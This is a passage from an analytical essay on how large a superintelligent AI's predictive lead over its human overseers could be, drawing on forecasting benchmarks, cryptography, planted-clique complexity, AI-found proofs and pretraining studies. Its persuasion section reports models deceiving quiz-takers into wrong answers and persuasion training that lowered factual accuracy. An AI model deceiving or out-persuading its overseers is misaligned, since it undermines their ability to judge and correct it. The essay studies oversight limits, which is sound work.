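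Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the result should be easier to predict, and found that the Las Vegas market's error was only slightly lower than the model's (13.2 points against 13.5). Alexander's comparison shows that world events are more predictable than football, but not how much the professionals still miss.

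To estimate that, he uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores 40 to 50. He then asks how high the best possible AI would score if its gain over the best people matched some earlier gain.

One of Alexander's three comparisons, or "anchors", comes from chess. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage. Programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because programs may still be improving. Three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore multiplies the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals by three.

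He also converts each score into a probability. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance, and the event will happen. The third column shows the average probability the best possible AI would assign to it.

| Earlier gain | Highest possible score | Average probability, if the event happens | Equivalent forecasts | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to betting market | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.02 |
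| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.03 |
| Best human to best machine at chess | 85 | 62% | 25% or 75% | 0.06 |

The last two columns follow from his figures if both the market and the AI are well calibrated. For example, an average of 54% on events that happen could come from an AI that answers 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, since $0.64^2 + 0.36^2$ is about 0.54. The Brier score would then fall from 0.25 to 0.23. On questions that the market considers a toss-up, the three anchors imply that the largest possible lead is between 0.02 and 0.06.

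These estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested to Alexander that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 40 would cut the team's advantage over the professionals from 15 points to 5. Adding three times that advantage to the team's score would then give a limit of 55 instead of 95.

Chess also differs from forecasting in that the rules and the position completely determine the best move, so a player's mistakes all come from limited computing. In an election forecast, some of the error is irreducible. This difference affects how much there is to gain, as well as how hard it is to build a superhuman forecaster. A chess player can be three pawns short of perfect play when an equally talented forecaster has almost no room to improve. Alexander accepts that chess suits machines unusually well, but he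 thinks this affects only the difficulty of building the forecaster.

### AI systems catch up with the best forecasters

In 2025, AI systems were still worse at forecasting than human experts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 language models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 and did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Lu extrapolated that models would match superforecasters before May 2027.

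AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters sooner than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI forecasters, with questions drawn from data series such as share prices and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would put it at least as far behind them 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test can fail to detect a difference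 that exists.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, since the Forecasting Research Institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* says that its first group of superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions. The institute compares them by adjusting their scores for question difficulty, and it warns that this method becomes less reliable over time.

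Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but teams of forecasters have consistently beaten individuals in experiments. An overseer with an important question would presumably consult a team.

Some AI systems are also suspected of copying market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analyst checked every entrant with enough resolved market questions. By August, 442 of them had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to doing so. Forecasters who stay close to the market price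 will get similar scores wherever the data limit is.

Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI "bots" on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'.

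| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's average score | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figure, which is far too small to distinguish from a tie (p = 0.935). Individual professionals also did worse against the bots. Nine out of ten beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

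The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He was still citing the July comparison, along with a Metaculus tournament.

### A plateau or a crossing

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes to test this by watching whether AI levels off near the best human forecasters, which would support the prediction, or keeps improving, which would show that people were never near the limit. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

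A tie doesn't show whether people are near the limit, because a system that is about to overtake them has to reach their level first. The change of about one point on Metaculus from spring to summer is also too small to show whether progress has slowed. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, or about 3.6 points either side of the average. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as in the coin problem. Narrowing it to one point either side would take roughly 1,300 questions, or about 13 tournaments of that size.

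Even a long plateau would be hard to interpret. AI forecasters learn from what people have written, and many read market prices before they answer. They could stall near the human level because they depend on human judgement, even if the data would support better forecasts. They also have faults unrelated to the limit. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the bots cannot open some web pages that people can read. Even so, a bot led a Metaculus tournament in August.

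There is a way to detect room for improvement without waiting for one side to win. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities $a$ and $b$ to an event, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average forecast is

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2} - o\right)^2 = \frac{(a-o)^2 + (b-o)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so whenever the two disagree, the error of their average forecast is smaller than the average of their errors. If they are equally accurate and typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.01. So if two equally accurate forecasters have the same data and disagree, neither is at the data limit.

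In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The two teams were evidently giving different answers, so combining them should have given a better forecast than either. (Some of the disagreement may have come from different information, in which case the combined forecast would benefit from having more data.)

Agreement among forecasters does not prove that they are near the limit. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%. All three may be close to the best possible forecast, or they may all be overlooking the same thing. Overseers badly need good forecasts of AI progress, and Alexander thinks forecasters do overlook something there, because the best people and the best machines have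 underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts doubt that the errors are systematic.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Persuasion isn't a prediction task, so the data limit doesn't strictly apply, but it raises a similar question about whether skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could.

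One experiment seemed to show a ceiling on persuasion. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested short messages written by 24 language models about ten American political issues on about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage came mainly from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

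A larger study then found that models could be much more persuasive than that apparent ceiling suggested. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and different colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the listener helped much less. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

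The earlier result was correct about single messages, but they are only one way to persuade people. In a conversation, the model can answer each objection as it comes up and produce relevant facts faster than almost anyone. This advantage would change overseers' minds even if they saw it as only speed.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human persuaders. Participants took an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model's suggestion about 68% of the time and the human persuaders' about 60% of the time. Participants earned less money when the model steered them towards wrong answers.

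That result tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more directly than a change of political opinion does, but it doesn't clearly refute it. The participants lost money because the model deceived them about the answer, not because they knowingly acted against their own interests. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, and a professional salesperson or con artist might have done better.

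### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The clearest sign of a low ceiling on prediction comes from social science. Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition they describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. Competitors received nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half of the families and kept others back to test the predictions.

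The best of the 160 teams explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship and 19% of the variation in grades, but only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables that the organisers chose with an expert's help did nearly as well. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

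There are two possible explanations for this. The records may leave out whatever determines the outcomes, which would make the irreducible error high. Or they may contain patterns that nobody can learn from about 2,000 families. With six times as many variables as families, the estimation error could be very large, as in the harvest example. A superintelligence with the same file would struggle in either case, but a file with a million families would help only if the second explanation were right.

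For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families. They concluded that both kinds of error were present. Some important events happened after the last survey, and no survey asks about everything that shapes a life. They expect many outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

Richer records do help predict some outcomes. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) trained a network similar to a language model on detailed registers covering the population of Denmark. The network predicted which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years, and did so better than life tables and several other methods. This doesn't overturn the competition's result, since death and school grades are different outcomes, but it shows that a result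 about one dataset need not apply to another.

### What doctors missed in photographs of the eye

Doctors had photographed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for about a century without knowing that the pictures showed whether a patient was a man or a woman. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on photographs from more than 284,000 patients. Given photographs of a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time. It also estimated a patient's age to within about 3.3 years on average.

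If the network's scores for men and women follow two normal curves of equal width, that figure corresponds to an error rate of about 9% on single photographs. Someone who had to guess would be wrong half the time, so information in the photographs let the network lower the error rate by about 41 percentage points.

Doctors had little reason to look for the difference, since they can usually tell a patient's sex by other means, and nobody had trained them for the task. Once researchers knew the difference existed, they could search for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) used a similar network to suggest where to look and found measurable differences in the blood vessels. So people can sometimes reduce a machine's lead by studying how it succeeds, although a doctor may not be able to see a measurable difference at a glance.

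Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists could not do. The researchers could not find any single feature that explained the networks' ability.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has an accepted limit of about two weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic. That limit dates back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimated that measuring the atmosphere's starting state ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

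But people had not reached the limit on forecasting within those two weeks. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) introduced GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Meteorologists had spent decades refining that system's equations, but the historical record contained regularities that the system had not captured.

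In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) then used GraphCast to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They ran forecasts for dates throughout 2020, compared them with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts fitted better. This reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

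Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on weather that had not happened yet. Adjusting the vast number of values in the atmosphere's starting state can also compensate for faults in the model, as well as correct errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the adjusted conditions to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21%, at four days. This suggests that some of the adjustments corrected real measurement errors, but much of the benefit seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

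Machine-learned models may also be unsuitable for testing the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made tiny changes to the starting conditions in Pangu-Weather, and the differences grew much more slowly than in detailed physical simulations. A model in which small errors hardly grow will make the weather look predictable for much longer than it is. Vonich and Hakim's study gives a reason to re-examine the limit, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast beyond two weeks with today's measurements.

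### Where people fall short, and why a ceiling is hard to prove

People seem closest to the limit on tasks where many of them have competed for years, they quickly learn whether they were right, and a few facts capture most of what can be predicted. Football betting fits this description well. Fragile Families fits it less well, though a few variables still contained most of the predictive information anyone could find. People were much further from the limit where the answer depended on combining many small details, as in a retinal photograph or the state of the atmosphere, and where nobody had thought to look. Geopolitical forecasting has features of both, because forecasters get clear feedback on short-term questions but a better forecast may depend on thousands of scattered facts.

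A failure to improve shows only that the methods people have tried do no better, while the data limit covers every possible method. For example, doctors had long seen no difference between men's and women's retinas, which would have looked like good evidence of a limit until a 2018 paper showed that a neural network could tell them apart from photographs.

Proving a limit from results requires cases with identical records and different outcomes. Suppose a hospital finds 100 pairs of patients whose records match exactly, and in 30 pairs one patient returns within a month and the other doesn't. Any rule that uses only the records must give both members of a pair the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least 30 of the 200 patients, or 15%.

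Such pairs are easy to find in short records but become almost impossible to find as records get longer. No two families are likely to match on nearly 13,000 variables. In 1969, Lorenz searched five years of weather data for similar pairs, days when the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere looked nearly the same, to see how fast they drifted apart. He found many mediocre matches but no good ones.

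## When more computing on the same data widens the lead

Even when the data fully determine the answer to a question, someone still has to work it out. Sample-complexity bounds assume every learner has unlimited computing power, so they don't account for any lead that comes from reasoning faster, or in a better order, about the same data.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes what data imply from what anyone can work out from them. If someone has three siblings and reveals only that the first is male and the second is female, no intelligence can tell the sex of the third. The author calls everything that follows from the data the "maximum inference". For a map of cities, this includes the shortest route through them, which could in principle be found by comparing the lengths of all the routes. But 200 cities allow about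 $2 \times 10^{372}$ routes, far too many for any computer to try. The author thinks science is similar, and that even if three frames of a falling apple did contain the law of gravity, no superintelligence starting from nothing could extract it.

The reason is that inferences build on one another. For example, nobody learns to exponentiate before learning to multiply. A system can skip a step only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else. The author concludes that training any AI system must be slow.

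This argument gives no figure for the number of steps, and the author concedes that it might be quite small. One commenter agreed that there are limits on how fast anyone can multiply, but would not back the whole of humanity in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. Another pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so whatever lets children learn so quickly from so little may be compact. (The author replied that turning DNA into a brain might add a lot of information, but came to agree that the total could be small.)

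Slow training would also protect overseers only temporarily. In the author's account, a trained system draws on a large store of patterns it has already worked out, and its developers can copy it. If no one can yet work out most of what the data imply, a faster or better-organised reasoner has plenty of room to get ahead.

### Forty letters of ciphertext

In 1949, Claude Shannon calculated how much of an encrypted message it takes to determine the key. A letter could carry $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7 bits, if every sequence of letters were equally likely, but in English it carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits is redundancy, and it exposes wrong keys, because a wrong key nearly always turns the message into gibberish. For a key of 128 bits and a message of $n$ letters, the number of wrong keys that still produce readable English is about

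$$2^{128 - 3.2n}.$$

After 20 letters, about 18 billion billion wrong keys remain. After 40 letters, about one remains, and after 50 the chance that any remain is about one in four billion. Shannon's unicity distance is the length at which the wrong keys run out, which here is $128/3.2 = 40$ letters.

With 50 letters, the data limit is practically zero. But there are $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about five trillion years on average to find the right one. An overseer who cannot read the message has an error of nearly 100%, so the bound allows a lead of nearly 100 percentage points. But a superintelligence that had to search for the key could not read the message either, so it would have no lead.

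Some ciphers can be broken without searching through the possible keys. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys and a unicity distance of 28 letters. Finding the key by trying keys at the same rate would take about six years on average. Puzzle fans solve messages somewhat longer than 28 letters with a pencil, because they can find the key piece by piece. A one-letter word is probably "a" or "I", the most common letter is probably E, and each good guess makes the next one easier. Designers of modern ciphers prevent this by making a nearly correct key produce output as meaningless as any other wrong key would.

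But designers can make mistakes. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that one of its models found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. If an attack reduced a 128-bit key to 64 bits of strength, the imaginary computer could finish its search in 18 seconds.

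No amount of computing helps when the ciphertext doesn't determine the key. Suppose someone shifts each letter of a five-letter word along the alphabet by its own secret amount and gets WNAIW. One key turns this into RIVER and another into WATER. A random key that is as long as the message and never reused keeps the message secret even from a reasoner with unlimited computing.

### A hidden group in a million nodes

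The cipher is hard by design, but similar difficulties arise in ordinary statistics. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a network of a million is linked. Someone then secretly picks a group and links every member to every other. Computer scientists call the task of finding that group the planted clique problem.

Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, puts the information-theoretic threshold for $n$ people at a fully linked group of about $2\log_2 n$, which is 40 for a million. The expected number of fully linked groups of 40 in a random network of a million people is about $10^{-43}$, so anyone who found one could be sure that somebody had put it there. But there are about $10^{192}$ possible groups of 40 to search. Even with shortcuts that reduce the work enormously, the search is far beyond any existing computer.

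Fast methods rely on the group's effect on the network as a whole. Each person has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. In a group of 1,000, each member has about 500 extra links, or one standard deviation. That is too few to pick out individuals, but enough for methods that combine the evidence from everybody. In a group of 40, each member has only about 20 extra links, and the group's effect is too small to distinguish from random variation.

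The size at which fast methods begin to work is therefore around $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000, and researchers have spent decades lowering the multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ required. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the best results so far and shows how the computing time grows as the group shrinks. One way to find smaller groups is to guess a member and discard everyone who isn't linked to that person. A correct guess removes about half the network without losing any of the group, so the group is easier to find. But most guesses are wrong, so the method has to try many.

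The table applies their results to a million people. The laptop performs ten billion steps per second and the supercomputer a billion billion. The figures leave out constant factors, which could make the true times much longer.

| Smallest group the method finds | Steps | Laptop | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | $10^{12}$ | 2 minutes | 1 microsecond |
| 332 | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 5 hours | 0.2 milliseconds |
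| 152 | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 100 years | 30 seconds |
| 76 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 50 million years | 6 months |

If the hidden group has 152 members, the supercomputer's owner finds it within a minute and the laptop's owner never does, although both have the same data. Both would find a group of 700, and neither could find a group of 30. A bound on sample complexity would be the same for both owners in all three cases.

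### What is proved and what is conjectured

A computational-statistical gap is the range in which the data contain the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the planted clique problem, the gap covers clique sizes from about $2\log_2 n$ to just below any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. Wein lists similar gaps in several other problems, such as finding communities in a network and finding a pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

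Mathematicians have proved that an exhaustive search succeeds above the lower threshold and that known fast algorithms succeed above the upper one. They have not proved that all fast algorithms must fail between the two thresholds. Since anyone can quickly check whether a proposed group is fully linked, such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

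The evidence for the conjecture is that whole families of algorithms provably fail in the gap. One family is low-degree polynomials, which add up simple patterns in the data. For example, a polynomial of degree three can count triangles of linked people. Wein notes that this family tends to include the best known methods for such problems, but warns against overconfidence. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that some high-degree polynomials have extra structure that makes them quick to compute, so a fast method could lie outside the family. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) accordingly treats its own results of this kind as conjectural evidence. Cryptographers are still confident enough in the conjecture that *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases an encryption scheme partly on it.

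The gap is defined by known algorithms, so its effect on the lead depends on whether there is a fast algorithm still to be discovered. If no fast algorithm exists, the gap limits people and superintelligences alike. If one exists but nobody has thought of it, which current mathematics can't rule out, a superintelligence might find it first and detect everything in the gap while its overseers detected nothing.

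### When more data replaces computing

The gap depends on having little data for the size of the problem. Suppose the investigators get 20 snapshots of the network, taken in different months. Members of the secret group are linked to each other every time, while a fresh coin toss decides every other pair each month. The investigators keep only the pairs that are linked in all 20 snapshots. An ordinary pair survives with probability $2^{-20}$, so an outsider keeps

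$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.95$$

links on average. Every member of a group of 40 keeps at least 39. The group now stands out at a glance, after about ten trillion simple checks that a laptop could finish within hours.

Even the supercomputer could not find a group of 40 from one snapshot, but with 20 snapshots the laptop is enough and the supercomputer has no significant lead. Wein notes more generally that gaps tend not to appear in classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed while observations accumulate. Overseers with limited computing power can therefore sometimes catch up by collecting more data, if they have time to wait for it.

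### Games and proofs

Some fields require no observations. The axioms of mathematics determine which theorems have proofs, just as the rules of chess determine the best move, so every mistake comes from limited computing. The data limit therefore doesn't prevent a superintelligence's lead from being as large as the overseer's entire error.

Chess and Go were early examples of how large such a lead could become. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games from their rules alone by playing against itself. In its main chess run, it played about 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and it overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero computed these games from rules it already had, so they were not new observations.

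*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* claims that learning must be slow. A commenter objected that AlphaZero had rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. The author answered a similar challenge by saying that several million games count as a lot of processing. Both are right, but overseers have to worry about elapsed time, and a machine can do a great deal of processing in an afternoon.

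Board games are narrow and have an exact score, so they were weak evidence about reasoning in general. Mathematics is much broader, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve its most famous problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force.

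Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of work without a break. A single figure for "speed" doesn't distinguish between working faster and having more agents work at once. If every step had depended on the one before, 9,999 of the agents would have been useless, so much of the work must have been possible in parallel, or the agents must have gained from trying many approaches at once.

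It is disputed how much of the credit belongs to computing. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a human idea that had already greatly narrowed the search. On 20 November, he and Alpöge released their own proof that the equations can break down with no outside force. They used AI heavily to produce the proof, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

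On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day in the *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

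Earlier that month, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-unsolved problem about the power of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

For more than a century, mathematicians had the axioms they needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis without any new observations, and some of the best of them worked on it. The AI systems had learned from an enormous mathematical literature, which helped them judge where to look, but mathematicians could read the same books and papers. So on this question the error from limited computing had been large for everybody, and nobody could have worked out how large by studying the data limit.

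These results show how much people without AI tools had yet to derive from their axioms. Most were joint efforts, so they don't measure an AI system's lead over people who have AI tools of their own. Anyone can now check the proofs by computer, which takes much less work than finding them did.

### Training on the same text with more computing

Mathematics is an extreme case because it involves no noise. Language models provide a test on ordinary data. Developers usually train them on as much text as they can get, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more computing from that of more data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) kept the text fixed at 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computing.

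They measured the average log loss in predicting the next token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They first used the usual method, and more computing soon stopped helping. When they made the model larger or repeated the text more often, the model began to memorise the text, and its predictions on new text got worse.

Two changes fixed this. The first was to raise the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay keeps a model's internal numbers small, which discourages memorising. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. Averaging cancels some of the models' individual errors, as it does with forecasters who disagree, and separately trained models may pick up different clues from the same text.

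With the stronger weight decay, the loss fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training.) For a model with $N$ billion parameters, it followed

$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

so 3.43 is the estimated floor for an infinitely large model. A second extrapolation gave the floor for an infinite number of infinitely large models.

| Method | Lowest loss, in nats | Equally likely tokens with the same loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
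|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 43 | 1 times as much |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 31 | 2.29 times |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 24 | 5.17 times |

The best system actually trained, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. So a gain of about fourfold is well supported, but the fivefold gain depends on the extrapolation.

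Kim and colleagues extrapolated their curves to unlimited text, and the loss levelled off at between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, which is an estimate of the irreducible error. The usual method's loss was about 1.8 nats higher. More computing and better methods removed 0.58 nats, or about a third of that excess. Removing the rest would require more text or a still better method.

None of these floors is the limit set by the data. The floor of 3.43 applied to one method, and an ensemble of only three small models went below it.

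Kim and colleagues had a trained model generate new text, then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The second model predicted better than the first, even though the first had generated the extra text. This result is consistent with the data processing inequality because everything in the mixture came from the original 200 million tokens. The first model had not used all the information in those tokens, and the extra computing made more of it usable.

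Later work found further gains, but also signs of where they end. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained models on 100 million tokens. An earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and beyond that more computing made it worse. By adjusting the training settings to the size of the model and adding ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same amount of computing and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. (Losses from different studies are not directly comparable, because the texts and the ways of dividing them into tokens differ.)

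In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) drew on Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted sum over many hypotheses. They saved many versions of a model during training, taught each new version partly from the one before, and gave more weight to the versions that worked best together. With 256 passes through the text, this lowered the loss from 3.048 to 3.003. Increasing the passes to 960 lowered it only to 2.987, so the new method gained nearly three times as much as almost quadrupling the computing. The new method also matched the older method's result after about 56 passes instead of 256.

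Rewriting the text may also help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to rephrase 200 million tokens and reported gains equivalent to having 1.48 to 1.80 times as much data. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the rephrasing model had learned from other text. For ordinary training, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the finding that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which new data is more useful.

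A superintelligence with the same text as its overseers could therefore learn as though it had several times as much. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. These methods also come from only a few years of human research, so their gains set a minimum for what better methods could achieve, but no maximum.

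### Hard problems with easy cases

Computational hardness limits even a superintelligence, just as the data limit does. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no machine, however intelligent, has a fast method for finding the shortest route through every possible set of cities.

But this is worst-case hardness, which means only that every fast method fails on some cases. The cases that come up in practice can be much easier. A computer can't try every route through the 200 cities in the essay's example, but good programs rule out most routes without examining them. In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and their colleagues proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Engineers also use programs that often solve logical puzzles with a million yes-or-no variables in minutes, even though the general problem is as hard as any in NP.

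An AI system doesn't need to find the perfect answer to be ahead, either. If a company's best planner finds routes 5% longer than the shortest and an AI system finds routes 1% longer than the shortest, the system is ahead even if no one can find the shortest route.

Encryption is different because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. The planted clique conjecture also concerns typical random networks, not just the worst ones. If the conjectures about them are true, such problems would hold back a superintelligence, but it might not need to solve them. For example, an intruder can guess a weak password or work out a key from how long a computer takes to use it.

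How much extra computing helps depends on how fast the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size $n$. Suppose an AI system has a million times as much computing as its overseers, and both use the same method.

| Growth in cost | Largest problem the AI system can solve, compared with its overseers |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000,000 times as large |
| $n^2$ | 1,000 times as large |
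| $n^3$ | 100 times as large |
| $2^n$ | 20 units larger |

If the overseers can search all keys of up to 60 bits, a system with a million times more computing can search all keys of up to 80 bits. It has a complete lead on keys of 61 to 80 bits and none on shorter or longer ones. A better method can help far more than the extra computing because it can move a problem from the last row of the table to one of the others. For example, the key to a substitution cipher has 88 bits, but a person can find it by hand.

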